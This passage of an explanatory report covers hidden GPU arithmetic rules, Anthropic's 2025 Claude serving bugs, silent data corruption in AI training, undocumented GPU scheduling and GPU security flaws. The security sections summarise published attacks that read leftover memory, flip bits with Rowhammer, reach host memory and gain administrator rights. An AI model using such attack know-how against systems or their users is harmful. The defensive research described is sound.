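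They used the results to write a program that imitates each instruction. They then tested the program against the GPU on more than a million sets of random inputs per instruction, and corrected it until the outputs matched bit for bit. The only exceptions were some codes for "not a number", which a chip returns for an impossible operation such as zero times infinity.

The paper's abstract counts ten GPU architectures, but its list of test hardware names nine GPUs. The table shows how many digits after the binary point they retain when they line up numbers for a sum:

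| GPU (generation) | 16-bit inputs | 8-bit inputs |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA V100 (Volta) | 23 | Not supported |
| NVIDIA T4 and A100 (Turing, Ampere) | 24 | Not supported |
| NVIDIA RTX 4090 (Ada Lovelace) | 24 | 13 |
| NVIDIA H100 (Hopper) | 25 | 13 |
| NVIDIA B200 and RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) | 25 | 25 |
| AMD MI250X (CDNA2) | Ordinary FP32 additions, with the tiniest numbers set to zero | Not supported |
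| AMD MI300X (CDNA3) | 24, with some rounding always downwards | 24, with a partial correction |

The weakness that DeepSeek noticed on Hopper also exists on Ada Lovelace, and NVIDIA removed it in Blackwell. On AMD's MI250X, training in a 16-bit format can fail because the chip replaces the smallest numbers with zero. PyTorch's developers had already reported this, and AMD fixed it in the next generation.

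The MI300X has a different peculiarity. Xie and colleagues had it compute

$$2048 \times 2048 - 2048 \times 2048 - 0.000001.$$

AMD's MI300X returns −0.25 for a calculation whose correct result is −0.000001. An instruction with a more usual rounding rule returns 0. The calculation adds a small negative number to two products of about 4.2 million each, which cancel out. Next to numbers of that size, the chip works in steps of 0.25, and it rounds the small negative number down to the next step instead of to zero. With random inputs, Xie and colleagues found that the errors skewed negative, whereas rounding towards zero would have spread them evenly. AMD's 8-bit instructions on the same chip contain an extra check that avoids such cases.

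NVIDIA and AMD kept the rules secret, which hid these effects from the people who had to work with them. DeepSeek had to discover the limited precision of Hopper's 8-bit sums by measuring it, and an assessor who doesn't know the rules can't predict which calculations will go wrong. The secrecy did not cause the effects, though. Hopper's sums would be just as imprecise if NVIDIA had described them in a manual.

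Outsiders have since recovered many of these rules. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) presents separate models of nine NVIDIA GPUs, also checked with many random tests, and *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) covers three AMD generations. *Hawkeye* (2026) reproduces GPU matrix multiplication on an ordinary processor, and its results matched the hardware's to the last bit in 100,000 random tests. The method has not yet been run inside a complete language model. If that works, it would help with recomputation, where a checker repeats part of the declared work on other hardware and has to distinguish rounding differences from a false result.

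Reconstruction from tests can also go wrong. According to Xie and colleagues, one early model of the tensor core had the wrong structure for the sum, and Valpey (2025) found mistakes in later accounts. A million random inputs without a mismatch is much better evidence, though the true rate could still be up to about three mismatches per million. Even a perfect imitation does not supply the missing specification, so it can't show whether a behaviour was intended. AMD's engineers may have considered the MI300X's −0.25 acceptable in exchange for a simpler circuit.

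### The degraded Claude answers of August 2025

A compiler or library defect differs from rounding because the result is wrong by the software's own standard. The best-documented case concerns Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, which runs on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. In early August 2025 some users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. At first Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from normal variation in feedback. By the end of the month there were so many that it opened an investigation, which found three separate bugs. Anthropic described them in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September 2025.

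One of the bugs was an error in routing, not arithmetic. From 5 August, Anthropic's servers sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to machines set up for much longer texts. A routine change to how traffic was distributed made this worse on 29 August, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of the people who used the programming tool Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. Some had many, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same machine. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished rolling out the fix on all platforms two weeks later.

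Another was a wrong setting that Anthropic deployed to its TPU servers on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and programmers got code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters.

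The compiler fault took longer to understand. In December 2024, Anthropic had noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. The model computed probabilities in BF16, but the TPU's compiler, XLA, could convert some steps to FP32 because the chip handles FP32 natively. Two steps that should have identified the same token as most probable could then give different results, and that token was dropped from the candidates. Anthropic installed a workaround.

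In late August 2025 Anthropic rewrote this part of the software to fix the precision problem itself, and removed the workaround, which it thought was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding another fault. Anthropic used an approximate search to find the most probable tokens quickly, and this search was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely candidates. When compiled for the TPU, it sometimes returned completely wrong results, though only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The fault also depended on which operations ran before and after the search, and on whether debugging tools were switched on.

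Anthropic confirmed the fault for the model Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after user reports that fitted the pattern. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. Its engineers reduced the problem to a small piece of code that gave correct results on ordinary processors and wrong ones on TPUs, and sent it to the compiler's developers. Meanwhile, they switched to an exact search, which had become fast enough, and moved some more steps to FP32.

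Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, and tries them on a small group of users first, but none of this caught the bugs. The company gives several reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token in the middle of an answer may not change the score. The evaluations were noisy, and the company relied on them too much. The bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the reports look like random variation. Finally, Anthropic's privacy rules limit engineers' access to users' conversations, so they often couldn't see the answers people were complaining about. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working installations from broken ones, and has promised to run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve customers.

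This is Anthropic's own account, and outsiders can't check it against the logs, but it is unusually detailed and much of it is unflattering. It gives little support to the idea that closed parts caused the trouble. Two of the bugs were Anthropic's own mistakes, and compilers with public code have bugs too. Anthropic did depend on the compiler's developers for a fix, and could only avoid the faulty function until then. The compiler bug was an accident. A compiler altered on purpose is a harder problem, because it could be built to behave well under test.

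### Relying on a safety test from another chip

Suppose a model refuses 10,000 dangerous requests on one type of GPU, and the developer then serves it on another. If the second chip differs only in how it rounds, the low rate of harmful answers should carry over, like other averages. The refusal of one specific request may not, because the two most probable tokens for that request may be almost equally likely.

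This depends on the rounding errors acting like random noise. Yuan and colleagues measured accuracy in mathematics and programming, but a model that loses no accuracy on a new chip could still refuse less often. Errors biased in one direction, like those on the MI300X, are less reassuring than errors that cancel out, although a bias in the last digits of a sum doesn't necessarily change the model's behaviour in a consistent direction.

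A defect like the one in the TPU compiler is more dangerous. If the first token of a refusal has a probability of 99% and the software drops it, the program must choose among the tokens that make up the remaining 1%, some of which may begin a helpful answer to a dangerous request. Anthropic reports no such case, and most people noticed the bugs as poor-quality responses. But the fault could cause one, and a safety test on GPUs would not reveal it.

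The obvious precaution is to repeat the safety tests on every type of chip that serves customers. For common behaviour this is affordable. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions $p_1$ and $p_2$, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real difference, the evaluator needs about

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

requests on each chip. To notice that harmful answers have risen from 1% to 2%, that is about 2,300 requests. To notice a rise from 0.01% to 0.02%, it is about 235,000, and someone or something has to judge all the answers.

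Comparing probabilities takes less work than comparing answers. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats differences between runs as shifts in each token's probability, which can be visible even when the final text is the same. An evaluator could feed the same text to both chips and compare the probabilities at each position. This would immediately reveal a dropped token if the prompt and batch size triggered the fault. For smaller shifts, someone would still have to work out how large a shift is harmless.

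An evaluation report should therefore name the type and number of chips, the number format, the batch size, and the versions of the compiler and libraries. The developer has this information, but an outside evaluator who uses a model over the internet usually doesn't, and can't choose the chip either. The two TPU bugs affected Anthropic's own service but not Claude on Amazon's or Google's cloud platforms. Someone who tested Claude through Amazon in the last week of August 2025 would have found neither bug, even though the model had the same name on both services.

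## Reliability: silent errors and undocumented timing

The TPU compiler fault behind some of the degraded Claude answers could affect every chip that ran the same program, whereas a defective circuit affects only the chip that contains it. When a defective chip returns a wrong result without signaling an error, engineers call this silent data corruption.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied such chips at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. They distinguish silent corruption from a crash, where the program stops, and from a detected unrecoverable error, where the hardware or software detects the mistake and ends the program before it spreads. Engineers know at once that something has gone wrong in both of those cases. A corrected memory error is less serious because the memory restores the flipped bit. Rounding is not a fault. Healthy chips of one type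 round identically if they perform the same operations in the same order, so a chip whose results differ under those conditions is faulty.

### Why a faulty circuit is often right

Each circuit on an accelerator has to finish its step before the next tick of the clock, which ticks more than a billion times a second. How long a step takes depends on the input. In the simplest kind of adder, adding 1 to the binary number 01111111 is slow, because a carry has to pass through seven digits to give 10000000. Adding 1 to 01111110 changes only the last digit. If a transistor in the carry path has become slightly too slow, the adder gets the first sum wrong and the second one right. Transistors also slow down at lower voltages and, in most conditions, at higher temperatures, so the same sum may come out right on a cool chip and wrong on a hot one.

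In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), also at ByteDance, repeated one matrix multiplication 920,000 times on a faulty GPU. One value in the result should have been about $-8.58 \times 10^{20}$, but the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. When they scaled the inputs up or down, the errors occurred only in certain ranges. On another GPU, they traced errors to the matrix unit in a single block of circuits. The general-purpose units in the same block gave correct results for the same inputs.

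Zheng and colleagues examined four GPUs that made mistakes in matrix multiplication. All four were correct in both 16-bit formats, but each failed in FP32, the 64-bit format FP64, or both. The researchers suspect that the high-precision circuits fail more often because they are larger. A GPU can therefore pass every test in the 16-bit format that dominates AI work and still get the FP32 steps between the multiplications wrong.

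Chips also get worse with age. Of ByteDance's confirmed cases, a quarter were found in tests before the GPUs entered service, another quarter within two months, a tenth within six months, and the remaining 40% after about a year. According to the vendor's analysis, heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance in the computing circuits.

Error-correcting codes do little against silent arithmetic errors. When a number is written to protected memory, a circuit computes check bits from it, then recomputes and compares them when the number is read. An arithmetic unit produces a new number, and there are no check bits for the correct answer to compare it with. If a faulty multiplier computes 2 × 3 as 7, the memory will compute check bits for 7 and store it without detecting an error.

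Even memory errors sometimes escape error correction. One of the eight faulty machines that Lei and colleagues examined closely had flipped bits in memory that did not trigger it, although Zheng and colleagues ruled out memory as a source of errors in their own cases. Attackers can induce memory errors, but ageing and manufacturing defects can also cause errors without an attack.

### Six events in 54 days, and the ones nobody counted

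Meta trained its model Llama 3 405B on 16,384 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. During a 54-day period the run had 419 unexpected interruptions, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026). Meta attributed six of them to silent data corruption, as Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, report. That gives

$$\frac{16{,}384 \times 54}{6} \approx 147{,}000 \text{ GPU-days per event},$$

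or about one event every day and a half on 100,000 GPUs. Six events are too few for a precise rate. If they occurred independently, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.2 times this estimate.

The figure also excludes undetected errors. Newer data from ByteDance suggest how many there might be. Lei and colleagues built a system called AEGIS that checks calculations during training, and ran it for 35 million GPU-hours. It identified 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, but only three of the incidents had caused a visible failure.

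| Count | GPU-days | Events | GPU-days per event | Average interval on 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, interruptions attributed to silent corruption | 885,000 | 6 | 147,000 | 1.5 days |
| ByteDance, all incidents that AEGIS identified | 1,460,000 | 18 | 81,000 | 19 hours |
| ByteDance, visible failures only | 1,460,000 | 3 | 486,000 | 4.9 days |

If ByteDance had counted only visible failures, it would have found a sixth as many events. But multiplying Meta's figure by six would be wrong, because the companies used different software and defined events differently, and ByteDance doesn't name its GPU model. The rate also changes as an operator removes bad chips. 13 of ByteDance's incidents occurred in the first half of the period and five in the second.

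ByteDance's count is incomplete. AEGIS checked only a sample of the matrix multiplications and did not cover some smaller operations, and other checks later found one more faulty GPU. Computer Architecture Today, a blog by researchers in the field, calls measuring the rate of silent corruption a contradiction in terms. Field studies of recorded errors can't supply that rate, because silent errors leave no trace in system logs (Meta, 2022). *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), for example, analysed two and a half years of error data from 1,168 NVIDIA GPUs, including A100s and H100s, but such data can show only how often GPUs fail with an error message.

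### Tests that faulty chips pass

In a closer comparison, Lei and colleagues tested AEGIS and the vendor's diagnostics on eight machines that had passed strict stress tests before entering service. AEGIS found faults in all eight when they ran a training task ten times on each, while the vendor's diagnostics, which take hours, found faults in two. An earlier study had reported that such diagnostics find about 70% of faulty GPUs. Lei and colleagues attribute the difference to the stress tests, which had already removed the chips with obvious defects. Zheng and colleagues report a similar weakness in synthetic tests, which missed over 60% of their defective GPUs.

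Some faults are too rare for a short test to catch. Zheng and colleagues replayed the work that had exposed each defect and counted how often the GPU got it wrong. The worst GPU failed every time, and the one that failed least often did so about once in 100 million replays. A tester who repeated the same calculation 10,000 times on that last GPU would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing the error. Adding instruments to watch more closely can make errors even harder to catch. On two of the defective GPUs, it changed the timing enough to lower the error rate.

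Zheng and colleagues compared defective GPUs with healthy ones and found that memory-error counts, clock speeds, temperatures and status registers didn't help tell them apart either.

Engineers therefore tend to look for a software bug first. ByteDance once started ten training runs from the same saved state. The model's error suddenly jumped in the first run. The jump recurred in the second, but the third and fourth runs were normal. The error also jumped in four of the later runs, at different points than in the first two. A programming mistake would probably have caused the jump at the same point each time. The engineers eventually took the machines out of service to look for a defective GPU.

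### Models trained on broken machines

Ma and colleagues, from Harvard and Amazon, obtained 15 machines that a cloud platform had withdrawn because of silent corruption. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both. The compiler fixed the order of every operation, and all the healthy machines produced identical results, so any difference came from the faulty hardware.

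In one part of the model, the worst machine got almost 3% of the values wrong, while three machines made no mistakes in that experiment. The effect on each training step was small. A training step adjusts the model along a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction and size of each adjustment, and the error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's size. When Ma and colleagues let the errors accumulate, the faulty machines' models drifted away from the healthy machine's model, but the training loss, the measure of error that engineers watch, stayed nearly identical.

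For most purposes such a model may be as good as the intended one. Ma and colleagues also trained an existing model further on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's, and their answers differed no more than if the training data had been shuffled differently. But on one machine the loss jumped near the end of training on CosmosQA, a reading test, and the finished model scored zero, compared with 90.8% for the healthy machine's model. Two other machines had similar jumps earlier, but training recovered.

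A developer would notice a score of zero, but smaller damage is harder to rule out. Ma and colleagues tested accuracy, not whether a model still refused dangerous requests. Their experiments were also short, and each model ran entirely on one faulty machine, which makes the effects easier to see than in a run with thousands of healthy machines. Altenbernd and Wiesner's *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) reports brief jumps and lasting drift in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Repeating the latest training step whenever an update looked suspicious limited the damage effectively.

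Much less is known about how silent errors affect models in use. NVIDIA itself calls the effects on both training and inference "poorly understood" in the abstract of an @Scale talk, *Silent errors in large scale LLM training*.

### What the chipmaker knows

A customer who wants to judge this risk lacks four kinds of information:

- test coverage, the share of possible circuit defects that the factory's tests would reveal;
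- screening criteria, such as how far below the normal voltage a chip must still compute correctly to be sold;
- failure rates for each product, by age and conditions of use;
- a complete list of known defects.

Researchers without access to the design can't easily fill these gaps. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes simulating faults in the individual logic gates of a production-class GPU, which took over three million hours of simulator time. Single-bit flips were a minority of the resulting bit-flip errors, so experiments that imitate faulty hardware by flipping one bit at a time may be unrealistic. But such a simulation requires the gate-level design, which makers of commercial GPUs keep secret.

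Chipmakers have understandable reasons for disclosing little about reliability. Failure rates would help competitors and could be used against the chipmaker in price negotiations or lawsuits. Detailed test criteria reveal something about the design, and a list of defects might help attackers. A single published rate could also mislead, since the rate depends on cooling, workload and maintenance. The chipmaker may not know the true rate either. If its diagnostics catch only two of eight faulty machines, its own statistics probably miss many faults.

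Companies still share information selectively. ByteDance evidently learned the vendor's explanation for the ageing of its GPUs. Semiconductor Engineering's *Ensuring AI Reliability* reports that experts from NVIDIA, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies wrote a white paper on silent corruption for the Open Compute Project, an industry group. Figures for individual products are rarer. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), on Meta's use of AMD's MI350X, lists silent corruption among three new kinds of failure that Meta had to resolve. It reports that the rate of training failures has more than halved from its peak and is approaching that of Meta's NVIDIA GPUs, but a buyer can't calculate from these relative figures how often either chip fails.

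Large operators can measure a lot themselves. The cloud platform in Ma and colleagues' study runs a small training job on each new machine, compares the output with known correct values, and tests the machine again when a customer returns it. ByteDance makes its training deterministic, so two healthy groups of GPUs given the same data must produce bit-for-bit identical results. Zheng and colleagues found that this slowed training by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%.

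AEGIS also uses checksums. If $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, then

$$(AB)\mathbf{1} = A(B\mathbf{1}).$$

The left side adds up each row of the finished product, and the right side reaches the same sums by a much shorter calculation. A large difference indicates a fault. In BF16, however, rounding can make the two sides differ even when the chip is working correctly, and Ma and colleagues found such checksums unreliable. Lei and colleagues got them to work by adding up the FP32 totals inside the multiplication, before the chip rounds them. This requires a routine that the operator can modify. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) points out that the most important multiplications in training run in closed vendor libraries, which an added layer of error checking can't modify. Closed software therefore makes hardware faults harder to detect, though it doesn't cause them. For an operator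 with suitable routines, the slowdown from checking is small. AEGIS slowed ByteDance's training by 0.86%.

At ByteDance's rate, a hospital with eight GPUs would see one incident about every 28 years on average. It can therefore learn practically nothing about the rate from its own experience and has to rely on figures from the vendor or from large operators. The average is also misleading, because errors recur on the same few defective chips. The hospital will probably never have a problem, but if one of its GPUs is defective, it may get wrong results repeatedly.

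### A result that arrives too late

Some systems also need their results on time. A car at 108 km/h travels three metres in a tenth of a second, so its designers need an upper limit, rather than an average, for how long the GPU may take to recognize a pedestrian. Anyone who signs a functional-safety certificate for the car would want to see how the designers derived that limit. When several programs share the GPU, the designers have to know the order in which it processes the programs' work.

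NVIDIA has published few details of its scheduling rules, so researchers have reconstructed them by experiment. Amert and colleagues derived some early rules by running test programs and observing when each part ran, and Yang and colleagues used a simplified version of those rules to calculate response times. In 2024, Bakita and Anderson's *Demystifying NVIDIA GPU Internals to Enable Reliable GPU Management* showed that this calculation and two other methods for guaranteeing response times rested on false assumptions. They tested nine NVIDIA GPUs, from the Pascal generation to Ada Lovelace, with a tool that reads the scheduler's state from registers on the chip, which they had learned to access from open-source driver code.

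Programs submit work to an NVIDIA GPU in queues called streams, and work in different streams should be able to run at the same time. But each stream needs a channel to reach the GPU, and on ordinary computers CUDA set up only eight channels for computing by default, at least up to version 12.2. When Bakita and Anderson used nine streams with eight channels, the ninth stream had to wait for a channel. With nine channels, all nine streams ran at once. With ten streams and eight channels, the tenth stream got a free channel before the ninth, although its work had arrived later.

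Yang and colleagues had assumed that work starts in the order of arrival. Suppose ten tasks arrive in quick succession, and each occupies the whole GPU for 10 milliseconds. The ninth should finish after 90 milliseconds. If the tenth runs before the ninth, the ninth finishes after 100 milliseconds, and a guarantee of 90 milliseconds is false.

The other two methods failed for different reasons:

- Capodieci and colleagues let an urgent task interrupt another by taking the other task off the GPU's list of runnable work. They treated a single list as a general rule, but this is a peculiarity of the Jetson TX2, a small computer for robots and vehicles. On the later Jetson Xavier, the interrupted task can go on copying data through a second list, and the urgent task may miss its deadline.
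- Elliott and colleagues reserved each of the GPU's copying units for one task at a time. On the RTX 6000 Ada, units that look separate to software can share the same hardware. A graphics program slowed another program's copying about twofold there, but hardly at all on the much older GTX 1080 Ti, for which CUDA reports the same number of copying units.

A driver or library update can also invalidate a correct analysis, because some of the rules are software settings. Bakita and Anderson found only two usable channels on a Jetson Xavier running CUDA 10.2, but four on a Jetson Orin running CUDA 11.4. Programmers can set the number themselves, but only those who know it matters will. If a new release changed the default, a timing guarantee could fail even if the chip and the application stayed the same. A careful carmaker would have to repeat the experiments after every update.

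NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service lets several programs share a GPU at once and limits each to a share of the computing units. *Hardware Compute Partitioning on NVIDIA GPUs for Composable Systems* (Bakita and Anderson, 2025) shows that two programs with 50% each could end up on the same half of the GPU. NVIDIA's documentation mentions that programs may share units, but many other properties of the service are undocumented. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature enforces fixed partitions in hardware, but it exists only on the most expensive data-centre GPUs and reduced performance by 6–15% in their tests. Bakita and Anderson instead built their own tool, using hardware functions they had to discover themselves. Their 2023 paper, *Hardware Compute Partitioning on NVIDIA GPUs*, had already used undocumented functions for a method that works on every NVIDIA GPU since 2013.

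NVIDIA's published manuals and driver source code helped the researchers a great deal, but they don't specify enough for a carmaker to derive a response time.

The cautious alternative is to run one program at a time, which NVIDIA's DRIVE OS software for cars supports. This avoids most of the unknown rules but wastes capacity. In one of Bakita and Anderson's measurements, an image-recognition network used only 40% of an RTX 2080 Ti's computing units on average. Designers also need to know how long each program can take when it runs alone, and the longest time they have measured may not be the longest possible. Wagle, Tong and colleagues investigated unexplained delays in CUDA programs in *Want Predictable GPU Execution?*, whose full title includes a warning about system management interrupts (SMIs). During an SMI, the host computer's firmware suspends everything else the processor is doing,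 which could make a program miss a deadline even if the carmaker knew every scheduling rule of the GPU.

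## Security flaws in firmware, drivers and memory

Wrong results can come from an attacker as well as from a defective circuit. An attacker may also steal data or take over the host computer. The software that manages an accelerator is an attractive target because it has so much control over the rest of the machine.

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA GPUs divide privileges. Ordinary GPU programs have the lowest privileges. Each program uses its own range of memory addresses, and the GPU looks up the physical location of each address in page tables. The kernel-mode driver, which is part of the host's operating system, sets up these tables. An attacker who gains the driver's privileges can read or change every user's prompts, answers and models on that GPU.

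Security flaws are most dangerous when customers share a chip. Container platforms such as Kubernetes let different customers' programs share a GPU, either by taking turns or by running at the same time. A computer with a single customer is also at risk, because a program without administrator rights might gain them through the GPU.

### Leftover data on Apple, AMD and Qualcomm GPUs

Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) found in *LeftoverLocals* that some GPUs let one program read data that another had left in local memory, a small, fast memory that GPU programs use as a scratchpad. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, about 5.5 MB leaked each time a program ran on the GPU. For a language model with 7 billion parameters, this added up to 181 MB per question, enough to reconstruct the model's answer with few mistakes. The attacker only needed permission to run ordinary GPU programs on the same machine, and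 the victim was unlikely to notice. The demonstration assumed that the victim used an open model, whose weights the attacker could download.

Sorensen and Khlaaf tested GPUs from seven vendors and reported the problem to them in September 2023. By 1 February 2024, two weeks after publication, the results were:

| Vendor | Test result | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Leak on an iPhone 12 Pro, an iPad Air and a MacBook Air (M2) | First reply three days before publication, confirming fixes in the A17 and M3 chips |
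| AMD | Leak on three GPUs | Confirmed the leak and was still investigating remedies |
| Qualcomm | Leak on two phones | Firmware patch for some devices |
| Imagination | No leak on the one device tested, but Google found it on others | Fix available to customers since December 2023 |
| NVIDIA | No leak | Confirmed that its devices did not leak |
| Arm | Some unexplained data, which Arm said was not a leak | Confirmed that its devices did not leak |
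| Intel | No leak | No reply |

Sorensen and Khlaaf suspected that NVIDIA avoided the problem because academics had found similar leaks on its GPUs years earlier. They also thought that many cloud services were probably safe, since large providers tend to rent out whole GPUs or physically divided ones, but they couldn't confirm this because they knew too little about how those systems work.

GPU makers originally built their chips for graphics, where a leak rarely had serious consequences. Sorensen and Khlaaf therefore called for a threat model describing the sensitive data that GPUs now process and how attackers might get it. They also wanted the industry to work out which layer of the system should enforce each security property, write this into specifications, and test and audit GPUs much more. They knew of no common specification for how GPUs must handle sensitive data, and no test suite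 that would reveal simple leaks across vendors. The specification of Vulkan, a programming interface that many vendors support, does forbid breaking an operating system's guarantee that one program cannot see another's memory, but several of the tested GPUs violated this rule.

### Bit flips in graphics memory

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge. If a program accesses some rows of memory cells very often, charge can leak from neighbouring rows and flip bits there, even if those rows belong to another program. Researchers described this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory in 2014. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated it on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 graphics memory. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia warns users some GPUs could be at risk of damaging cyberattack*, a single flipped bit reduced a model's accuracy from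 80% to about 1%.

Four more attacks followed in 2026. *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, tested 25 NVIDIA cards and found nearly all the RTX A6000s vulnerable. The attack used a flipped bit on the GPU to read and write all of the host computer's memory. GeForge, by a different team, had much the same effect. Tom's Hardware reports that GeForge caused 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060 and 202 on an RTX A6000.

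Error-correcting code (ECC) can repair a flipped bit. The IOMMU, a unit in the host, limits which parts of the host's memory a device may access. GDDRHammer and GeForge reached the host only with the IOMMU off, which is the default setting according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

The GPUBreach attack worked even with the IOMMU enabled. Lin and colleagues used it to steal encryption keys and model weights from the GPU's memory and to gain administrator rights on the host. They also changed NVIDIA's matrix library in the GPU's memory, which reduced the accuracy of several models to 0%, from as high as 80%, without changing their weights. An operator who compared a hash of the weights with the original would therefore not have detected the tampering.

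| Attack | Cards with bit flips | Most serious reported effect | Protections during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | Model accuracy down from 80% to about 1% | ECC off |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | Access to all host memory | ECC off, IOMMU off |
| GeForge | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | Access to all host memory | ECC off, IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | Administrator rights on the host | ECC off, IOMMU on |
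| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | Administrator rights on the host, shown on the A6000 | ECC on, IOMMU on or off |

### Thirteen months of advice to switch on error correction

In a July 2025 notice, NVIDIA advised customers to enable ECC and said that the risk "varies based on DRAM device, platform, design specification, and system settings" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). Owners could learn little from this about the risk to their particular card. ECC can also slow a GPU by up to 10% and takes up about 6% of its memory, which gave some customers a reason to leave it off. The GPUBreach team found two cloud providers that rented out cards with ECC off by default.

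The advice was reasonable at the time. ECC on these cards appears to work on blocks of 16 bytes. It corrects one flipped bit per block and detects two, but three can go unnoticed. If $N$ flipped bits fall at random among $M$ blocks, the expected number of blocks with two flips is about

$$\frac{N^2}{2M}.$$

GPUHammer produced eight bit flips in half a gigabyte of memory, which contains about 33.6 million blocks. If flips land at random, the expected number of blocks with more than one flip is about 0.000001. ECC can correct one flip per block, so it would almost certainly have corrected all eight.

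*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found far more bit flips, about 94,000 in a quarter of a gigabyte of memory on an RTX A5000. For 16.8 million blocks, the formula predicts about 265 blocks with two flips. The researchers counted 306 blocks with two flips and two with three.

The researchers made these counts with ECC off. With ECC on, an RTX A6000 had an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each one made the GPU unusable until a reset. The researchers also gained administrator rights on the host with both ECC and the IOMMU on, but this depended on the one suitable undetected error they found. With the 26 suitable errors that ECC detected, they could take over the host only when the IOMMU was off. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports a takeover with ECC on for all four card models. The paper demonstrates this only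 for the A6000, because the researchers used the others through a cloud provider that offered no way to switch ECC on.

NVIDIA revised its advice in August 2026. According to OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, NVIDIA now advises customers to combine ECC with the IOMMU, monitor memory errors, and use data-centre products where they need higher assurance. NVIDIA also says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host, though the GPUThor results give more support to the claim that it limits the route than to the claim that it blocks it.

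GPUThor found no bit flips in the data-centre cards it tested (the A10, A30, L4 and L40) or in workstation cards of the later Ada generation. GPUBreach did not target server GPUs with high-bandwidth memory, such as NVIDIA's H100, because nobody had demonstrated Rowhammer attacks on them. The attacks have therefore not been shown to work on the chips that run the largest AI models, but they have been on the RTX A6000, which a hospital might use to run a smaller model.

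A test that finds no bit flips is only moderately reassuring, though. Lin and colleagues tested one gigabyte on each of these other cards, and they leave open whether the memory is immune or has a different defence that a better attack would get past. GPUHammer found eight flips in four sections of an RTX A6000's memory, and a year later GPUThor found about 57,000 in four sections on the same model.

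### Checking a repair to closed firmware

Public notices about security fixes can be very short. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) lists several NVIDIA products, gives one exact version number, and refers readers elsewhere for the rest. A customer who installs such an update can still check a few things:

- The version number that the device reports should match the notice, and the hash of the installed file should match the vendor's release, if the vendor publishes one.
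- Specialists can compare the old binary with the new one to see which instructions have changed. This sometimes reveals what the flaw was.
- If researchers have published a test for the flaw, the customer can run it before and after the update.

A public test was very useful for LeftoverLocals. Sorensen and Khlaaf repeated their test on Apple devices in January 2024, before Apple had replied to them. The iPad no longer leaked, but the MacBook Air still did. Apple then confirmed fixes for two newer chip series but did not tell them which patches it had installed on which devices, so the owner of an older MacBook could only find out whether it was fixed by testing it. The leak appears reliably on vulnerable devices, so a clean result is good evidence that this particular leak has gone.

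For bit flips, a clean test result is weaker evidence of security. A customer who enabled ECC in 2025 and reran GPUHammer would have seen no corrupted data and might have considered the problem solved, but the card was already vulnerable to GPUThor, a later attack.

Customers also have to trust that the vendor's update removes the cause of the flaw and doesn't merely block the published attack, that the same mistake does not exist elsewhere in the firmware, and that the update adds no new problem. An auditor with the source code and the means to rebuild the binary could check these three points. Customers would still have to trust that the vendor's list of affected products is complete.

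Rowhammer flips bits in the memory cells themselves, which a firmware update can't replace, and OSG warns that a driver update alone does not fully solve the problem. Customers can check whether protections such as ECC are on, but TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* notes that this might require a login to NVIDIA's partner website for earlier models. Error counts help to detect an attack, but the GPUThor team found that the counter for corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand. The GPU retires a memory row after it detects a double flip, but not after a triple flip that goes undetected. An administrator therefore can't rule out an attack just because the error log looks normal.

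### Does secrecy make accelerators less secure?

People who say that closed code is less secure may be making any of three claims. There is little evidence that secrecy causes flaws, some that it delays their discovery, and the most that it prevents outsiders from confirming repairs.

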